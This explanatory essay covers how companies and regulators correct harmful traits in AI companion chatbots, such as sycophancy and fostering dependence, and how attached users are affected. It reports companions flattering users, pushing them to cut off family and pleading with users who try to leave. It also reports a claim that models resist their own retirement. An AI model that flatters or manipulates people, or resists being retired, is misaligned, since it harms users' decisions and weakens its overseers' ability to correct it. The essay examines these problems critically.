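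In a trial of the interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then published a help page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. It advises people to try newer models as soon as they hear about a retirement and compare them on the conversations that matter most. Users can also turn on memory so that the new model learns their preferences, or ask Claude to review their favourite conversations and write instructions for itself.

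This advice is useful for someone who misses a tone, but it could undo a correction. If Paul's favourite conversations are those where the companion took his side, instructions based on them may bring back the flattery. The page also covers only software, and includes no suggestion that a distressed user talk to another person.

Anthropic carried out its full retirement process for the first time with Claude Opus 3. It notified developers on 30 June 2025, about six months before retiring the model on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users could keep using the model after that, and developers could apply for access. Anthropic did not promise to keep other models available, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it keeps running. Claude Opus 3 had also expressed an interest in sharing its "musings",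 so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months.

Anthropic gave less notice before retiring later models. In *Model deprecations*, it promises developers at least 60 days, and the four retirements it scheduled between February and September 2026 came 60 to 62 days after they were announced. The promise doesn't cover people who use the Claude app.

The outside assessment *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* welcomed the commitments as good first steps that left much to do. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again "someday". That hope is probably sincere, but it comes with no date, and attached users who can't tell whether a companion is coming back may find it harder to stop waiting.

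### A procedure for correcting a trait

A company could combine the better parts of these cases in six steps.

1. Explain the trait and the reason. The company should describe the behaviour in ordinary words, give an example and admit its own part in causing it. It should do this in its own name, outside the chat.
2. Warn users early, with one date for the change and another for the end of any legacy access. If the old version won't return after that, the company should say so.
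3. Let people preview the new behaviour by sending the same message to both versions. The software should keep these trials out of stored memory unless the user chooses to save them.
4. Let people export their chats and memories in a format they can read without the app. Some will use the files to rebuild the old companion, flattery included, and a few may get caught in repair cycles. But Paul wrote half of those conversations, and he may simply want to keep them.
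5. Offer human support. Users need a member of staff who can answer questions and a list of crisis services for their country. A moderated forum could also help, since Soulmate's users relied on one another.
6. Prevent the companion from pleading with the user or blaming the company.

The companion's replies need particular care because users will ask it what happened. PsyPost describes a small survey in which Replika users saw their chatbots as fellow victims of the 2023 censorship, and this seemed to strengthen the bond. One user remembered the chatbot's past help and felt it was time to "be here for her." If a corrected companion hints that the company has silenced it, a loyal user may feel obliged to rescue it.

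A model may produce such replies without being instructed to. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues that many models are averse to their own retirement, and quotes Claude Opus 4 describing "a tightening. A pulling-back" at the thought of ending. Such text could be very distressing for someone who loves the companion and has three days left with it, whatever the text shows about the model. Before sending the notice, developers should ask the companion "Are you going to die?" and "Did they do this to you?" in many different ways, and correct any answer in which it begs for help.

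The companion can discuss the change with users. It could reply, "The company changed how I answer when you tell me about a quarrel. There's a notice in your settings. What have you noticed?" It can also encourage the user to talk to other people, as Allur did when Coyote was grieving.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that a positive story about what happens to the companion may make an ending less distressing. Hepp's story about a hurricane seems to have helped him in this way, but he wrote it himself and knew it was fiction. If a company announced that a companion had left on a long journey, it would be misleading users about its own decision. It could instead let users write their own endings and state the facts in its notice.

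### How much warning to give

Some evidence supports giving users a warning. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end than when it stopped suddenly. The warning helped strongly attached people most. But the experiment compared a warning with no warning, so it doesn't show whether three months' notice is better than one week's.

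*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) proposes 30 days' notice, export and grief support. The paper follows one autistic woman who lost her Replika companion of six months to a software update. Although her case can show what one user needed, it can't establish how many days' notice is right.

One serious drawback of long notice is distress. A person who cries all night at the news, as Coyote did, may spend the next three months counting down and growing more attached.

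Giving notice also prolongs the harm that the trait does. Suppose a company has a million users, and each day its companion's flattery pushes 10 of them into a serious decision that is hard to reverse, such as leaving a job or a family. Two weeks' notice would allow 140 such decisions, and 90 days' notice would allow 900. To justify the extra 76 days, the company would need good evidence that they spared users a great deal of distress, and no such evidence exists.

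Two to four weeks' notice seems a sensible compromise for most corrections of tone or everyday flattery. It gives people time to read about the change, try the new version and save their conversations. The evidence for this range is thin, so a company should revise it if its users do better with more or less time.

A company is justified in changing a trait immediately when it has credible evidence that the trait could cause severe or irreversible harm and no narrower measure would contain that harm. Encouraging suicide clearly qualifies, as does sexual talk with children. Evidence can be credible without a court ruling. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) reports that hundreds of people have contacted the lawyer Meetali Jain and blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency. These are allegations, and they don't show how common such harm is.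 But a company that can reproduce the alleged behaviour in its own tests shouldn't leave it running for another month so that people can say goodbye.

How much notice users need also depends on how long they have lived with a trait. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering April 2025 update within days with little harm to users, because hardly anyone had had time to get attached to it. Replika's users had spent years with their companions. Luka, Replika's maker, didn't check ages, so it had a case for suspending erotic role-play at once until it could tell adults from children, but this didn't justify leaving users to guess what had happened. A company that makes an emergency change should still explain it the same day, with support staff already in place.

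The company can often block the most dangerous replies immediately and give users notice before making the other changes. For Paul's companion, that would mean blocking replies that encourage cutting people off at once, then introducing the retrained model a month later.

### A sample notice

This invented notice follows that plan. Paul's company would send it by email on 1 March and also show it in the app, outside the chat.

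> **We're changing how your companion responds to quarrels**
>
> Your companion often tells people they're right after hearing only one side of a quarrel. We trained it too much on replies that people liked, and that was our mistake.
>
> From today, it will no longer encourage you to cut someone off when it knows them only through you. If someone is hurting or threatening you, it will still take your side and help you find support.
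>
> On 1 April we'll introduce a new version that also stops judging who was right in everyday quarrels. We've tried to keep its warmth and humour, but it may feel different. You can try it now in Settings.
>
> You can keep using the current version, with today's change, until 30 June. After that, we won't bring it back.
>
> You can download your chats and saved memories at any time. If you decide to leave, we'll refund the unused part of your subscription.
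>
> If this news is hard for you, you can reply to this email and a member of our staff will answer. You might also want to tell someone you trust. If you're thinking about hurting yourself, please call your local emergency number or one of the crisis lines listed below.

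## When regulators force the change

Paul's company could choose its own dates and write its own notice. A company that changes a companion because of a new regulation may have less freedom, and people can lose a companion that did them no harm. In July 2026, new rules on human-like AI took effect in China, and several large technology companies removed the companions their users had created, although the rules did not require them to.

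### What China's rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The Measures took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, translates all 32 articles into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and similar tools are exempt only if they provide no such interaction, so a general chatbot that lets users create a boyfriend has to comply.

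| Subject | What providers must do or avoid | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships | 8 |
| Manipulation | Not manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests | 8 |
| Social contact | Not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service | 10 |
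| Crises | Step in if a user's life is in danger, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | 13 |
| Minors | Offer no virtual partners or relatives to under-18s, and get a guardian's consent before offering other human-like services to under-14s | 14 |
| Chat records | Let users copy and delete their chat history | 16 |
| Long or dependent use | Remind users of the time every two hours, and remind those who seem dependent that they are talking to AI | 18 |
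| Leaving a chat | Stop when the user asks, without prolonging the conversation | 19 |
| Ending a service | Tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, publish a notice promptly | 20 |

Sources differ on whether the ban on inducing dependence also requires damage to users' relationships. Latham & Watkins join its parts with "and", which suggests that it does. Sixth Tone uses "or", which would make dependence enough. The Chinese text, as reproduced in 郭 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, has only a comma there. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reads the rule more broadly, as targeting dependence itself, whatever the chatbot says.

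The rule on social contact is narrower. As reproduced in 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), it bars providers from making the replacement of social contact a "service goal". A lonely user who stops seeing friends therefore doesn't prove a breach, but a company that rewards its engineers for keeping people online all evening might struggle to deny that replacing social contact was its aim.

None of this bans companions for adults. Article 18 requires a reminder when a user seems dependent, which would be pointless if every service with dependent users had to close. Article 6 encourages companionship for older people, and CGTN (2026) reported that a Cyberspace Administration official acknowledged the benefits of human-like AI in elderly care.

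If Paul lived in China, his companion would probably break the rules by taking his side about everything and encouraging him to abandon his family. The company behind it could comply by making the correction it already plans. Article 19 also covers pleading with users who say goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a service to stop, which could cost a large company far more.

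### What the companies chose to do

Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao and NetEase Cloud Music's Miaoshi were the first to announce that they would remove their custom characters. MLex's *China AI chat apps pull agent features ahead of emotional-companion rules* (2026) reports that both announcements came in June, with removal due by 30 June for Yuanbao and 14 July for Miaoshi. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed with notices in early July.

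羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) describes those notices. Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", and a message on Qwen's platform cited upgrades and maintenance. Neither explanation mentioned the new rules. Qwen gave two dates, 10 July in the platform message and 15 July in a reminder to users. Both companies advised people to save their chats by taking screenshots or exporting the text. Qwen's users could therefore keep a transcript if they acted before the closure, contrary to the newsletter account that Qwen offered no export. Doubao's users could still read and save their old chats until 15 October.

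*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the closures to the rules. The timing makes that connection hard to doubt, but "force" is too strong. *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (Trivium China, 2026) reports that Alibaba was taking the feature offline until it could work out how to comply, and that ByteDance acted for the same reason. Regulators had not yet published the detailed standards that companies needed, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Yicai Global).

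The best evidence that closure was a choice is that ByteDance referred Doubao's users to a sister app, Maoxiang, where they could create new characters. It evidently thought it could offer companions lawfully somewhere.

Keeping the companions in Doubao may not have seemed worth the risk. The app had 382 million monthly users in June, according to Sixth Tone, and most presumably wanted an assistant. Suspending new registrations would have hurt the whole business, while removing the companions mainly hurt the people attached to them. The Measures required age checks, crisis procedures, safety assessments and some form of notice, but let companies decide whether adults could keep their companions, how much warning to give, and whether to help people move.

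### How users responded

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years but never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents", she said in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Some users deleted the apps in protest, and others uploaded their chat histories to rival apps to revive their partners. A social media campaign urged people to phone the companies and the authorities.

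One user's experience supports both the rules and the complaints about the closures. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen who had modelled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the chats, and they made it harder for her to move on. But the character was more attentive than her ex had been, and she came to value it more than her memories of him.

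This is close to what worried the regulators. But when Doubao removed the character, Chen joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to have another copy made on a different platform. She said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back. The removal interrupted her dependence but didn't end it, and she turned to services that might have weaker safeguards.

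### The case for the rules and the case against

A companion can do harm over many months without sending a single message that a filter would block. 法治日报's legal commentary *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) argues that each reply may be acceptable while the replies together amount to emotional manipulation, so regulators need to examine how a company designs the interaction and what it wants to achieve. Paul's companion fits this description, because "You've got me" is kind to hear once but does more damage when it is the answer to every quarrel, night after night.

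Supporters also think the rules will improve the industry. A law school dean whom 郭 quotes expects companies to stop competing on how immersive and habit-forming their products are. Yolanda Ma, an AI governance specialist, told ABC News that the regulation tried to balance the interests of providers, users and the guardians of minors.

董 and 汪 (2026) accept the need for regulation, but object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures define key concepts imprecisely, don't make clear which companies count as providers, and identify vulnerable users too crudely. They want separate duties for companies that serve users directly and those that serve them indirectly, and want regulators to consider a user's mental state. The second change would matter in practice because the Measures single out children and older people, while a depressed 30-year-old gets special attention only after showing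 signs of distress or dependence.

Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in February, in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. The closures also support this warning. A demanding rule without detailed standards gives a company an incentive to withdraw a product it could have repaired.

Another objection is that removing companions does nothing about the loneliness that leads people to use them. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) wants policymakers to find ways to support people who seek social comfort. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told ABC News that she had relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age.

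Song also repeated a widespread suspicion that the government wants women to give up virtual partners and have children. The government does encourage births, but the Measures don't mention this, and concern about dependence and suicide is enough to explain the rules. Users have more reason to worry about political control, because Article 8 also forbids content that conflicts with "socialist core values". A company that edits a companion to comply may therefore change the companion's opinions as well as its flattery.

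### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors before any law required it to. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first, and it planned to lower that limit in the following weeks. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos and stories, and the company soon introduced a more structured form of interactive fiction.

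Character.AI was under pressure from a lawsuit, regulators and lawmakers. Megan Garcia had sued it in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been deeply attached to one of its chatbots. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026) discusses her suit together with the Raine family's case against OpenAI. The US Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and two senators proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly.

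The company removed the whole activity because of that question. A filter can block a sexual or suicidal message, but it can't stop a 15-year-old from spending every evening with a character that never gets bored. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused the deaths in those cases.

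Four weeks of shrinking access gave teenagers some time to say goodbye, which is more than Replika's users had. Nobody knows how well this worked. Do and colleagues included the ban among the disruptions they studied, but their forum data end 14 days after each event, and most posts don't reveal the writer's age. Teenagers could also have lied about their age or moved to an app with fewer safeguards, and Character.AI's own figures wouldn't show moves to other apps.

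An age ban can also affect adults. Suppose an app has 20 million users, 2 million of them minors, and its age-estimation software wrongly classifies 5 percent of adults as minors. The app would lock out 900,000 adults until they proved their age. An adult with a long-standing companion might first learn that something had changed when the app asked for an identity document.

Character.AI has kept the restriction through its bankruptcy, and the planned sale excludes minors' accounts.

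### Italy's fine against Replika's maker

Italy dealt with Replika through data protection law. In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros, well over a hundred times the maximum fine in China's Measures. European law allows a company to use personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract. The Garante found that Luka had not properly identified the ground for each use of people's data, and that its privacy policy didn't explain these uses adequately.

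The decision also covered Replika's lack of age checks. Luka introduced some after the 2023 emergency order, but the Garante still considered them deficient. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

These are serious faults in an app that people use to discuss their sex lives and their grief, but none of them is a personality trait. Luka could have corrected them all and still offered a companion that flattered adults or begged them to stay. The emergency order affected attached users much more, because it led Luka to block the app in Italy for adults too.

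### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it may apply to general assistants as well as companion apps. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a published procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable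 measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 does not cover flattery of adults. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a companion, but legislators removed that restriction. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from companions that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he thought it might amount to a total ban.

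Washington State went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It prohibits several techniques for prolonging minors' use of a companion, including excessive praise meant to create attachment, simulated romance, and expressions of loneliness or guilt when a young user tries to leave. Because these are character traits, a company could comply by retraining the character, though a teenager attached to a virtual boyfriend would lose the romance.

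*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft rules with the New York and California laws. In 辛's account, the American laws treat users as able to decide for themselves what sort of relationship they want, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft treated users as vulnerable and gave the state a role in protecting their human relationships. The contrast holds for adults, but for minors, Washington's law is much closer to the Chinese approach.

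A company can comply with all three American laws and still replace an adult's companion overnight, without giving notice or offering a way to keep the old one.

### European consumer law on changes to a service

The European Union has a rule that comes closer, although legislators didn't write it with companions in mind. Directive 2019/770 covers contracts for digital content and services, and EU countries have had to apply it since January 2022. It can protect users who pay with money and many who provide personal data instead. Article 19 applies when a company changes a continuing service beyond what is necessary to keep it in line with the contract. The company must meet these conditions:

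1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The user pays nothing extra.
3. The company tells the user about the change clearly.
4. If the change harms the user's access or use in more than a minor way, the company gives reasonable advance notice in a form the user can keep, such as an email. The notice describes the change, its date and the user's options.

If the harm is more than minor, the user can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The company then refunds any payment for the remaining period. The user doesn't have this right if the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still conforms to the contract. The company decides whether to offer the old version, so a user can't insist on keeping the old companion.

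Whether Article 19 applies to a correction depends partly on what the contract promised. A company could argue that a companion that encourages suicide was never fit for its purpose, and that the correction only makes the service match what was promised. For the same reason, the uncorrected version would be a poor candidate for the unmodified option. Removing everyday flattery is harder to describe as a repair if the company sold the companion as always taking the user's side.

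Users may also struggle to show that the harm is more than minor. The directive's preamble calls for an objective assessment based on the nature and purpose of the service and on features such as quality and functionality. A paying Replika user who lost erotic role-play in 2023 could point to a missing function, but Paul could only say that his companion no longer sounded like herself. A court might conclude that his service still worked.

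Even a successful claim gives an attached user little. Someone who paid $69.99 for a year of Replika and ended the contract after seven months would get back about $29. The directive also lets users retrieve content they created, but it is less clear whether that includes the companion's replies. China's Measures are better on this point because they let users copy the chat records.

### What each kind of rule does for people already attached

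A law that prevents a company from offering a companion can affect new and existing users very differently. Someone who has talked to the companion every night for two years will miss it, but a new user won't.

| Kind of rule | Effect on the harmful trait | Effect on people already attached |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Removes it from the services that comply | They lose the companion and may look for a substitute |
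| Behavioural requirement | Weakens it if the company makes an effective correction | They keep a changed companion, or lose it if the company closes the service |
| Duty of orderly transition | Leaves it in place for the notice period | They get time, information and perhaps their records or a refund |

A ban is easiest to justify when the whole activity is inappropriate for a group, as with sexual role-play for children. It is a poor way to treat dependence in adults, because the people it is meant to help experience the most sudden loss. A ban always removes what sustained the relationship, which a correction may preserve.

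A behavioural requirement is better for Paul because it targets what his companion does to him and leaves the rest of the relationship alone. It works only if the company can tell when it has complied. A regulator could require the company to reduce how often the companion endorses both sides of the same quarrel, and could publish the test and the pass mark. A requirement such as "Do not induce dependence" is much harder to test, so a cautious company may remove the companion instead.

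Regulators can add a duty of orderly transition to either kind of rule. It would require companies to give early notice, explain the change honestly and let users export their chats, though a company could skip the notice if the danger were severe. China's Measures contain part of this duty, but Article 20 doesn't say how far in advance companies must tell users, so roughly ten days was apparently enough.

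That notice could have been much longer. The Chinese government published the Measures 96 days before they took effect. If it had published the technical standards with them, ByteDance and Alibaba could have spent those weeks trying to correct their companions, and warned users in the spring if they couldn't.

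## Judging whether the correction worked

After correcting a companion, a company has to find out whether users are better off. The first evidence is usually user protest. In August 2025, protest led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days, before anyone had published a study of what users had lost. Protest may point to real faults in the new version, but a company that simply gives in to it may bring a harmful trait back.

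### What GPT-4o's defenders wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts on X, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described practical reliance on it, such as a creative business built around its habits. Six percent did both. One user wrote of their companion Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

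Lai then used software to search the posts for three kinds of language: complaints about losing the choice of model, claims about rights, and expressions of grief or betrayal. Claims about rights appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and in 14.9 percent of the others. Grief was also a little more common in posts about lost choice, at 19.3 percent compared with 13.4 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. Taking away the choice may therefore have given people a separate grievance without deepening their grief.

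The most striking result, and also the weakest, is that 51.6 percent of posts using coercive words such as "forced" also claimed rights. That is 16 of 31 posts, and the 31 may come from fewer than 31 people, because the average account in the study posted about four times. Someone who writes "forced" is also likely to write about rights, so the link may partly reflect vocabulary. Lai calls the result suggestive.

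*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, by Yiwen Wu, follows the campaign for longer, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent the style and quality of its replies, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together. A post could count under two reasons.

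The demands were more varied than the hashtag suggests. In 42 percent of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o. In a slightly larger share, they wanted it to explain itself or take responsibility. Users objected to routing, filters and other interference with the model's behaviour in 21 percent, and wanted a fairer transition, with more notice or better replacements, in 12 percent. OpenAI could have met several of these demands without bringing the model back.

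These percentages are rough. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, classified the posts, and Yiwen Wu has so far checked its coding of reasons but not its coding of demands. Wu compared the answers of five AI models and one person on 200 posts. They agreed fairly well on the main categories but less well on which combination of reasons a post contained.

Expressions of attachment also seem to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours of the backlash. Seventy-eight percent of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, against 38 percent of the English ones, which contained more insults, jokes and criticism of how OpenAI runs its platform. Naito suggests that Japanese users think of themselves more in terms of their relationships. But the sample is small, and the two groups may differ in age or in how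 they use ChatGPT. Jokes are also hard to classify, since a person may joke about a loss because it hurts. A company that read only the English posts might underestimate how upset its Japanese users were, while one that compared the two groups might mistake a difference in writing habits for a difference in feeling.

### What protest is evidence of

Posts like these can't show what share of users opposed the change, because a search for #keep4o mostly finds people who want to keep GPT-4o. The 6,270 accounts amount to about one for every 110,000 people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, but most people don't campaign on X, so we can't infer much about the other users' views from their silence. People whom a correction helps are especially unlikely to post. If the woman with one month's rent saved keeps her job because a new model mentioned the rent, she has no reason to campaign about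 the change.

Counting posts gives the most weight to the people who post most often. The accounts in Yiwen Wu's study posted almost ten times each on average, so a company should count accounts as well as posts.

An invented example shows how much a company can learn from the fact that people protested. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its correction also damaged something valuable. Protest would follow 95 percent of damaging corrections, but also 80 percent of sound ones, because attached users dislike most changes. When the protest comes, the chance of damage rises only from 30 to 34 percent:

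0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

A specific complaint that the company can check can be much more informative than ten thousand posts like "bring her back". Suppose users report that the companion now answers news of a death with a list of phone numbers, and engineers reproduce the fault. If they would find a fault like this after half of the damaging corrections and a tenth of the sound ones, finding it raises the chance that this correction did damage from 30 to 68 percent.

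In some posts in Lai's study, users made specific complaints that GPT-5 was less creative than GPT-4o, deflected blame and ignored their emotions. OpenAI could have tested each claim by giving both models the same messages.

### Whether a pleasing model recruits its own defenders

Some critics would give protest even less weight. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. Naito similarly argues that once many people are attached to a model, a company has little time left to change it without resistance.

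On this view, training a model on approval makes people fond of it, and they will defend it whether or not it does them any good. Their defence then shows only that the training worked. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues lend this some support, since participants often described a sycophantic model as objective or honest. Users who mistake flattery for honesty may sincerely campaign to keep a model because they believe it is honest.

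But the same reasoning would dismiss any testimony from satisfied users. Pupils would also protest if a school fired a good teacher, and nobody thinks their affection proves that she manipulated them. A company that accepted the argument in full could treat protest as a symptom of dependence and silence as consent, so nothing its users said could count against it. Campaigners noticed this problem, and in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, including portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. A user can't easily rebut this by saying she feels well, because her critics would expect her to say so.

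People don't reliably like flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. GPT-4o's defenders must therefore have valued something besides agreement, or liked agreement that was too slight for them to notice.

A better approach is to ask what each user is in a position to know. After a year of his companion agreeing with him, Paul is a poor judge of whether it advised him well about his family. But he can reliably report that the new version has forgotten his sister's name or lectures him when he mentions a beer. Many claims fall between these two kinds. When a user says that a companion lifted her depression, the company could ask for evidence that flattery is unlikely to have produced, such as whether she has gone back to work or what a friend of her choosing has noticed.

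### Whether newer models lost their empathy

Many of GPT-4o's defenders said its successors were cold. To check this, Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each of 14 conversations. Eight conversations were about mental health, and six were typical of companion use, such as a lonely retiree's daily chat. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

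| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could be due to chance, but the changes in crisis detection and advice safety almost certainly weren't. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

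Keeman and Keeman think users missed GPT-4o because it was less predictable. It occasionally gave unusually deep replies, and people remember those better than a steady run of good ones. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, yet users never became as fond of it. The researchers answer that far fewer people chatted with o4-mini.

The study can't show that the models were equally empathetic, because it didn't include an equivalence test. Its scores also come from EmpathyC, a commercial tool made by Michael Keeman's company, and nobody had compared them with the ratings of human clinicians. The researchers told all three models to "be warm", which may have reduced the difference that users were complaining about. They also tested GPT-5-mini, but the main replacement for GPT-4o was ChatGPT's new default, GPT-5, which is a larger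 model.

The study casts doubt on the claim that newer models can't respond to feelings, but it doesn't show that users imagined their loss. The judge rated how well a reply recognised and validated an emotion. A companion could score 9 for that and still have lost its sense of humour or the way it said good night.

The results also show why relying on one overall score is risky. The tool combines its ratings into a single trust score, which rose only from 9.07 to 9.20, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that looked only at this score would have missed both the better crisis detection and the riskier advice.

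### OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance

Since October 2025, OpenAI has included emotional reliance in the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and estimated that 0.03 percent of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 42 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about reliance. OpenAI also estimated that, in actual use, the updated model gave about 80 percent fewer replies that broke its guidelines on reliance than the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

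OpenAI's automated tests give a score from 0 to 1, which is the share of replies that comply with its policies on reliance. OpenAI first reported these scores in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), followed two weeks later by *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). In 2026 it introduced a harder test, in which a simulated user responds to the model and tries to draw it into bad replies. This test scores every reply, while the earlier one scored only the last. OpenAI published results for its reasoning models in July in *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and for everyday chat in August in *GPT-5.6* (2026).

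| Published | Replies scored | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Last reply only | GPT-5 (August), 0.507 | GPT-5 (October), 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Last reply only | GPT-5 Instant (October), 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.945 |
| July 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.5, 0.915 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.953 |
| August 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.5 Instant (June), 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol (August), 0.961 |

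The first row complicates the case for removing GPT-4o in August 2025, because the GPT-5 model in use later that month passed only about half of these tests. The large improvement came with an update in October. OpenAI gave no score for GPT-4o, which may have done even worse. OpenAI also built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the August model's low score.

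These scores can't reliably be read as a single trend. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 in October, but OpenAI gave the same version 0.688 in November, so the test had evidently changed. Comparisons within one row are much safer.

Even on the same test, scores sometimes fall from one model to the next, so a company can't assume that a correction will survive its next release. On the test with simulated users, OpenAI reported 0.985 for GPT-5.4, 0.915 for GPT-5.5 and 0.953 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that its newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.82 for reliance while the older voice mode scored 0.88, even though the company had chosen cases that the older one handled poorly.

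OpenAI described the August 2026 model as largely comparable to its predecessor on reliance, and found no increase in undesired replies when it tried the model with real users. Still, the score fell from 0.989 to 0.961, which means 39 failures in every 1,000 replies instead of 11. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-reply conversation would rise from 20 to 55 percent. The true figures should be lower, because failures probably cluster in a few conversations and most real users are less difficult than the simulated ones. But someone who talks to a companion every night sees thousands of replies a year, so even a small drop in the score can mean many more failures.

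Real use is the better test in principle, but bad replies are so rare that few appear in a small trial. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with its predecessor among real users, the new model seemed slightly worse on reliance, but the margin of error was wide. OpenAI keeps measuring after launch, when far more people use the model, and uses the results to decide whether to add safeguards such as routing.

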